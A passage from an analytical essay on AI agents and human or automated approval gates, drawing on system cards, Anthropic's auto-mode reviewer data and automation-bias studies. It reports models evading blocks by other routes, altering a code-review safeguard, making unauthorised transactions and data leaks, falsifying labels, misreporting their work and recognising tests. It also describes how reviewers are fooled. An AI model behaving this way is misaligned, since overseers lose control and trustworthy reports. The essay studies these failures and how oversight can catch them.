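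Some agents also made matters worse; in the worst case, customers suffered about 50% more degraded service than if nobody had touched the system. One agent aimed 35% of its changes at parts of the system outside the incident it was handling, though no agent attempted a forbidden operation such as deleting the whole test environment. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, and each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best models would do on an ordinary day. But they show that an agent can be fairly good at finding causes and still bad at repairs.

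Sellers' own accounts are less useful here. In an example from AWS, its agent investigates a slow checkout by looking for evidence against three possible causes: a recent settings change, a slow payment provider and an overloaded pool of database connections. It keeps only the last. Looking for contrary evidence is a good method, but AWS claims that such investigation "can help reduce mean time to resolution" without giving figures for repair time or for how often the agent is right.

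### Tests of destructive actions

An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still damage something while repairing it. AI companies test for this before a release and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's risks. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model must complete a task without overwriting a user's changes and data, which the testers insert into its workspace while it works. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. It scored 0.44 for both avoiding overwrites and completing the task correctly.

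OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, set in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user. The table gives the share of runs with each kind of unwanted outcome.

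| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

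Astra is the more careful model, and telling Sol when to ask made a large difference. But a payment or a leak can be as irreversible as a deletion, and Astra still caused some of both. A rate of 0.0% in a limited number of runs also doesn't mean the true rate is zero.

These rates also depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to protect users' data about 17% of the time in the first test and took destructive actions 2.9% of the time in the second, and neither figure is the *q* of the shop's agent.

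For an estimate closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools and had another model flag misconduct. The serious category includes deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags in that category, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into the live system. These counts are probably the most informative of the figures, though they cover only one company and only the misconduct that the flagging model detected.

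An approval gate also depends on the agent accepting a refusal. In another of OpenAI's tests, just after an automatic reviewer had blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error instead, Sol looked for another way to carry out the forbidden action in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, but they are a good reason to enforce limits through credentials.

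Companies write many of these tests for their own models, and outsiders sometimes find problems that the companies' tests miss. Astra never attacked the out-of-bounds systems that OpenAI planted in a set of hacking exercises. In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulated exercises, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade it more explicitly.

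Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested only 9.6% of the time. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in cases where neither model mentioned a test, so awareness of testing doesn't seem to explain that improvement, unless the models recognised tests without writing it down.

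### Whether agents describe their work truthfully

An engineer at an approval gate usually decides from the agent's own account of what it found and did. OpenAI tested the accuracy of such accounts with coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false reports, such as claiming to have run a check when it hadn't. The model Sol misreported its work about four times as often as the model Astra. When OpenAI disabled the search tool and asked a question that required a web search, Sol failed to admit that the tool was disabled about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI's products include instructions against such behaviour, but OpenAI ran both tests without them.

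In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When told in its instructions what harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. However, in some conversations after a falsification, it repeated the false claim to a person or withheld the correction.

An omission, such as Sol's failure to mention the disabled search tool, can be harder to catch than a false statement. If the shop's agent writes that it has verified the backup, the engineer can ask for the result, but if it couldn't open the backup and doesn't mention backups at all, a busy engineer may not think of them. Requiring a test restore, as suggested earlier, would reveal the problem.

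### Claude Code's automatic reviewer

A second model can review an agent's requests when a person can't read them all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how its coding agent does this. The reviewer is mainly meant to stop honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. For instance, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it starts deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones.

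Actions go through three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so the agent does this without review. The same goes for narrow kinds of action that the user has allowed in advance.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because people can review them through version control.
3. The second model reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

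This is close to sorting actions by reversibility, with the weakness that a file in the project folder may not be under version control.

The review has two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions.

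| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Whether it is worth adding depends on how much a harmful step could lose. With the earlier numbers (one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and a good one is worth $20), and ignoring the cost of running the model, the full review (the filter plus the reasoning stage) is worth about 9 cents on a step that could lose $200, while the filter alone loses $1.51. On a step that could lose $500,000, the filter alone is worth $465 and the full review $415. An organisation could therefore reasonably skip the reasoning stage for its most destructive actions and send whatever the filter blocks to a person.

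In Claude Code, a blocked agent is told why and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually adds one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because an agent can make persuasive excuses, for example that the user had implicitly agreed, and removed the results of its tools because files and web pages may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewer did worse on the overeager actions. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for.

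This protects the reviewer from persuasion, but it also prevents it from checking a diagnosis. If the shop's engineer writes "delete the old orders", the reviewer can see that the user requested the deletion, but not the disk graph with the runaway log or the message that last night's backup failed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. When one user said to clean up a pull request, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. At the shop, it could likewise take "free up some space" as permission to delete orders. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

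The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample comes only from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. It therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to notice. Anthropic built both the test and the reviewer. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, so a newer model may do better.

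Even with a 9% miss rate, the shop would lose about $25 on average each time it let the agent propose the $500,000 deletion, so it should still forbid that step. Anthropic likewise warns against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Experiments can show how careful human review usually is and how the automatic reviewer compares with 1,053 people.

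## Experiments on how often people catch a wrong proposal

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Before the change, it tested whether the reviewer is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through approval requests. In the main experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught about one dangerous command in seven.

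### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. The automatic reviewer judged the same commands.

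The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and we can calculate the rest of the table from that.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

With so many testers, chance can't explain the gap, since sampling error would put their true catch rate between about 12% and 16%. For anyone who wants both kinds of review, the important result is that testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the program allowed. They would have caught about 16 if people and the program made their mistakes independently, so it seems that commands which fool the program tend to fool people too.

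The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic reviewer's stayed the same. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

### What these catch rates are worth

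In the gate formula, a reviewer prevents an average loss of *q*·*c*·*L* per proposal. With one harmful proposal in 1,000 (*q*) and a loss of $500,000 (*L*), the experiment's catch rates (*c*) give the following values.

| Who reviews | Catch rate | Loss prevented per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 13.6% | $68 |
| Automatic reviewer alone | 89.0% | $445 |
| Both | 89.6% | $448 |

Human review is worth about $65 per proposal when there is no other reviewer, using the earlier figures for the cost of a review and of wrongly blocked proposals (about $2.60 together). Adding it to the automatic reviewer prevents only another $2.85 of loss per proposal, which leaves about 25 cents after those costs. An engineer paid $60 an hour would use that up by spending 15 more seconds on each request. Even together, the two reviewers catch less than the roughly 96% of wrong proposals needed to make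 this deletion worth allowing.

These sums assume that the shop's harmful proposals are as easy to recognise as Anthropic's dangerous commands, and that each would cost the full $500,000. The $2.85 also assumes that people pay as much attention after an automatic reviewer has checked the proposals as they do without one. The engineer may read less closely, because once the program has removed 89% of the harmful proposals, only about one in 9,000 of those left is harmful. But an engineer who is asked about two deletions a month may read them much more carefully than a tester reads the fiftieth request of a session. If that engineer caught half of what the program missed, the extra review would prevent about $28 of loss per proposal instead of $2.85. So Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes production changes themselves doesn't necessarily conflict with its own data.

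### Limits of Anthropic's experiment

The testers were not working on their own code, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. An engineer who will have to explain missing orders to the shop's owner has more reason to read carefully. I would expect higher stakes to help, but the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* offers little support for this. Developers who work on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did.

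 *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) relies on what developers report about themselves, though, so it shows less than an experiment would.

Anthropic also sells the product, chose the dangerous commands and published the result while announcing a change that depends on it. An outside check by Apollo Research gives some reassurance about the automatic reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of synthetic examples built to find its weak points, and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. These rates are roughly in line with the 11% of dangerous commands it missed.

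A bigger problem is that Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers or the program wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment. A reviewer that refused everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) paired each dangerous command with a harmless version that had the same user request and the same command text but ran a safe tool. Automatic reviewers that judged only the text blocked both versions. A high catch rate on commands that look dangerous may therefore come with many needless refusals.

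### Why people miss rare dangers

Harmful proposals are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors described this problem in 2005 in visual search, where observers look for a target among other objects. When experimenters make targets rarer, observers miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in at most a tenth of the searches. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found a logarithmic relationship:

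detection rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log(frequency of the target)

The detection rate fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency and was extremely low for the rarest items.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation. When targets are rare, observers want stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. They also raise fewer false alarms.

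Wanting stronger evidence is sensible if both kinds of mistake cost the same, but not if a miss costs much more. A reviewer who wants to keep losses low should block a proposal when

P(harmful) / P(harmless) > *G* / *L*

If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and a good proposal is worth $20, how readily a reviewer should block depends on what a harmful one costs. If it also costs $20, the reviewer should block only on a warning sign that is at least 999 times as common among harmful proposals as among harmless ones. If it costs $5,000, a sign four times as common is enough. Engineers who judge their own reviewing by how often they are right will drift towards the 999-times standard, because approving everything is right 99.9% of the time.

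Approving a command differs from searching a picture because the engineer has only a few lines to read but, unlike a baggage screener, may not be looking for anything in particular. Some laboratory misses are also slips, since observers who could correct their last answer caught mistakes they had just made. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a plausible reason for poor catch rates at approval gates, but we can't estimate its size there from visual search experiments alone.

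Programmers also seem to judge poorly when to look more closely. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether to check further based on whether the program visibly worked. A deletion that gets the shop's checkout working again would pass that test.

Rarity also complicates the advice to measure the catch rate by planting harmful proposals. If the shop made every tenth request a harmful one, its engineers would soon start watching for them, and the measured catch rate would be higher than the normal one. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command per session, which is probably far more than most developers see.

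### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments usually test whether people catch a wrong diagnosis rather than a dangerous command. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

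| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the field according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look worse than it was. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, which would make deferring to the system quite reasonable from their point of view.

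The difference between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice presumably raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and had a high error rate, 12 in 40. A more reliable system would mislead radiologists less often, but they might also be less suspicious when it was wrong.

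A smaller experiment avoids the first problem by having each reader examine the same brain scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 cases, in some of which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In those cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience seems to have protected them completely here, though nine readers in three groups are too few to be sure.

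Wrong reassurance can be worse than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Similarly, the shop's engineer might not open the backup log after the agent reports that the backup is fine.

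Computer prompts can also lead the best readers to miss more cases. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an older study in which prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discerning readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discerning.

In an experiment on four language models, the models also deferred to wrong claims. The top model gave up a correct reading of a medical image in 1 of 13 cases when an image tool contradicted it, and in 10 of 13 when the contradiction was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The sample is tiny, and the two conditions differed in more than the source of the contradiction. Still, the result supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its automatic reviewer.

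### Doctors advised by language models

A language model gives fluent reasons for its recommendation, whereas a radiologist sees just a rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

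Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, so the drop on those cases would be about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, but the course wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

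In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions both unaided and with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's unaided answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor adopted the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor resisted the wrong answer 64.6% of the time. Resistance fell from 92% to 35% when the wrong advice came with a supporting citation.

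The doctors' 64.6% is much higher than the testers' 13.6%, but it covers only cases in which the doctor already knew the right answer. It is therefore closer to a best case than to the catch rate of an approval gate, where the reviewer often has no answer of their own.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. Most approval gates also make disagreeing harder than approving, since approving takes one click, while an engineer who rejects a repair still has a broken checkout and has to find another fix.

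### Physicians who approve an AI's draft

Google's g-AMIE comes closest to separating diagnosis from approval in medicine. It is a version of Google's medical AI that may interview patients but may not advise them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios:

1. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text, while a second program checks each reply and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice.
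2. It writes a case note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. An overseeing physician reads the note next to the transcript and can edit both the note and the message.
4. The physician approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The overseers had a median of 12 years' experience. They also reviewed drafts by early-career physicians and by a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. They approved the message in 93.3% of cases for both g-AMIE and the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group, and in 80% of cases for the early-career physicians.

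Independent physicians then judged the results. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The judges considered the overseer's final decision right in half of the cases. In 43.3% they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 6.7% they thought there was too little information.

The gate formula leaves out this kind of harm because it covers only allowing or blocking a proposal. A reviewer who can edit may also damage a good proposal. If the shop's engineer shortens the agent's plan and happens to remove the test restore, the approval step has made the deletion more dangerous.

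But the overseers had little room to improve g-AMIE's work. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of the result, since very good drafts are easier to make worse than better. The overseers also had no special training for the task and couldn't contact the patient. They may have disagreed with the judges about what makes a good note.

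Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. The transcript was on the same screen, so the overseers could compare the note with what the patient had written. A diagnosis is much harder to check this way.

The study doesn't provide a catch rate because nobody planted errors in the drafts. It does show that review can take less time than doing the work, since overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in earlier research. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) later tested AMIE on real patients at a Boston clinic, with much closer oversight. Physicians watched every conversation for safety problems because the AI presented possible diagnoses directly to patients. The researchers acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources. A clinic that needs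 a physician to watch every interview saves little physician time.

### When experts do better

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, and four without. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with expert knowledge tasks unlike their work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

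This is a serious objection to applying the 13.6% to the shop's engineer. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but like the crowd workers they had no stake in the outcome. But the survey compares only a few studies, which differ in many other ways. Wrong suggestions also badly misled the mammogram readers, even though they were experts on a familiar task.

Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most studies that found automation bias asked participants for predictions, which are harder to check than facts about the present. The shop's deletion involves checking the backup and predicting whether anyone will want the orders, and the engineer is more likely to rely on the agent for the prediction.

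People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation from a decision aid, and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice raises *r* in the gate formula, and a higher *r* matters much less for a $500,000 deletion than for a restart.

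*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, also provides some reassuring evidence from ordinary medical work. A classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, so the physicians were probably not copying its assessments. But the trial didn't test how they would respond to wrong advice, and physicians who ignored the chatbot altogether would have produced the same result.

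Most experiments also can't show whether people become less careful over months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people assisted by algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. Their definitions imply that

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

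The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the algorithm's help, and the habituation effect is the change that comes from having had that help all along. If an AI raises a doctor's accuracy by 12 points at first but growing deference later lowers it by 8, the lasting gain is 4 points, while a short trial would measure a gain close to 12. Of the two trials of language-model advice, one gave each doctor 6 cases and the other gave each doctor 16, numbers a busy clinic can get through in a day.

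## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown, and when

Anthropic's testers saw a finished command and had to accept or reject it. The shop's engineer could instead see only the agent's diagnosis, choose a fix before seeing the agent's, or read the arguments for and against the deletion side by side. Researchers have compared such arrangements since at least 1990. A wrong diagnosis generally does less damage than a wrong recommendation, which is a good reason to show reviewers only the diagnosis when a wrong step would do serious harm. The evidence for the other arrangements is weaker, and only one of the experiments below tested an arrangement with an AI agent that carries out tasks.

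### Diagnosis or recommendation

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury gave people a simulated air-defence task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid either described the status of an aircraft or recommended how to identify it. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) reports that people with an imperfect aid did better when it gave them only status information.

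A later experiment with pilots shows how much damage a wrong aid can do. Ice on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small wing at the back, can cause a stall, in which the iced surface stops producing enough lift. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that diagnosed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time.

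Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the pilots stalled.

| Aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Right | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

Weighting the last two rates by how often the aid was right gives

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

So at this level of reliability, pilots would have stalled less often without the aid. If the stall rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even.

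These rates combine the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that accurate information helped with either display, while wrong information hurt performance more with the command display. This is probably because pilots with a status display still have to work out the response, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies. Wrong information also hurt performance more when the icing condition was unfamiliar. With only nine pilots in each group, the size of these differences is uncertain.

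Bragg and colleagues conclude that commands may be better when a pilot has to react at once, even if some of them are wrong, while a status display may be better when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has time to think. The shop's deletion meets both conditions for a status display, since the loss would be permanent and the engineer can enlarge the volume in the meantime.

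### How a suggestion changes a plan

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied suggestions that were more like an agent's plan. They tested three versions of a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, took part, ten with each version:

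- With the first, the pilot drew a route leg by leg, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitude.
- With the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The third did all this and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

In one of the four test cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. A route further west was better.

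| Version | Chose the poor route | Worked out more than one direction in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Suggestion from the start | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nearly all the pilots who saw the suggestion from the start still worked out an alternative. But several of them plotted the western route, rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence near the end, and then fell back on the computer's route without examining it as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

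So the number of alternatives a reviewer considers is a poor measure of how well they examine the proposal itself. The shop's engineer could look into the restart and the bigger volume, find a fault with each, and approve the deletion because it is the only option left.

The gap between one pilot in ten and four in ten is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The evidence is firmer in an easier case, where all 30 pilots flew north around a line of storms. Eighteen of the 20 who had the computer's suggestion took it, while only two of the ten who drew their own route chose the same one. Six of those ten kept further away from the storms.

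Layton and colleagues attribute this to what the pilots looked at. Drawing the next leg made pilots zoom in on where the shorter route passed close to the storms, and consider that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who were given a suggestion mostly judged the whole route on a national map, where it looked fine. The researchers had not predicted this effect and admit that they, much like those pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

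This somewhat supports AWS's rule that people must delete resources themselves, but an engineer who pastes the agent's command is like a pilot who looks only at the national map.

Working without suggestions also has drawbacks. In another case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots in this group had never looked at the winds. In the thunderstorm case, one pilot's route used 24% more fuel than the better western route. The shop's engineer might similarly take longer to find a remedy, or pay for a bigger volume than the shop needs. These drawbacks are usually worth accepting for an irreversible step, but probably not for a restart.

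Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report results from 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. A suggestion that appeared early in a person's own evaluation affected both how they assessed the situation and which plan they chose. An agent that sends its diagnosis and recommended deletion in the same message may therefore lose much of the benefit of giving a diagnosis.

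Offering several options doesn't clearly solve the problem either. In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had participants pick the most dangerous enemy target in a military simulation and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Hora de Carvalho describes the four kinds of aid:

- an information aid that listed every pairing of target and unit, with the distances
- a decision aid that ranked all the pairings
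- a decision aid that showed only the best three
- a decision aid that recommended one.

Correct aids made people faster but not more accurate, and wrong ones made them less accurate. When the aids were right 80% of the time, mistakes by the decision aids reduced accuracy more than mistakes by the information aid. When they were right only 60% of the time, the type of aid made little difference.

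So the case for withholding the recommendation was stronger when the aid was more reliable. An agent that gives the shop's engineer three ranked repairs is still making a recommendation, even though the engineer chooses among them.

### The 2014 meta-analysis and its critics

In 2014, Onnasch and co-authors published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated and correlated the ranks with the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation correlated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51), but with worse performance once it had failed (−0.34) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, which is the boundary between a diagnosis and a plan.

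This supports stopping the AI at the diagnosis, but it is only indirect evidence about approval gates. In these experiments, "failure" meant the machine stopped working and the person had to do the task by hand. The shop's engineer faces a different kind of failure, in which the agent keeps working and proposes something harmful. The researchers also ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations measure how consistent the pattern was but not how much harm it did.

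Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern holds for trained people in complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four experiments show no consistent pattern.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures did not change their performance but improved their awareness of the situation. The improvement was large (a partial eta squared of 0.30, meaning the level of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis).

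This is a good reason not to apply an average from student experiments to a control room or a hospital. But of the five experiments with participants who weren't students, only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

The icing experiment is one of the five, but the meta-analysis included only its pilots' performance when the aid was right, so the average that Jamieson and Skraaning criticise leaves out the 89% stall rate. The flight-planning experiment isn't among the 18. Both experiments used professional pilots on tasks close to their own work, and in both, wrong advice led some of them to make worse decisions. These two experiments are better evidence for the shop than the meta-analysis, even though they are small and decades old.

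Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that ranking systems by level of automation is of little use to designers. They quote a US aviation report on airlines that had told pilots to use fixed levels of automation. Several dropped them and let pilots combine features to suit the situation. The shop could similarly take the agent's recommendation for a restart, but only its diagnosis for anything that destroys records.

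### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the agent does recommend an action, the software can hold the recommendation back until the engineer has chosen a remedy. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three other groups had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often, but still followed some. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

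A 30-second delay costs 50 cents if the engineer earns $60 an hour. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the harm is $200, even a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of only 20 cents per proposal, so the delay can't pay for itself. For the $500,000 deletion, at the same rate of harmful proposals, the delay pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

Deciding first only helps people who can work out an answer. The 46 doctors described earlier answered unaided first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. An engineer who knows the checkout service well can write down "runaway log, stop the program" before looking at the agent's plan, but one who joined the company last week may write down a guess and then abandon it when the plan differs.

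Participants also answered first in both experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about scalable oversight, or how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. On their own, they were right 55% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

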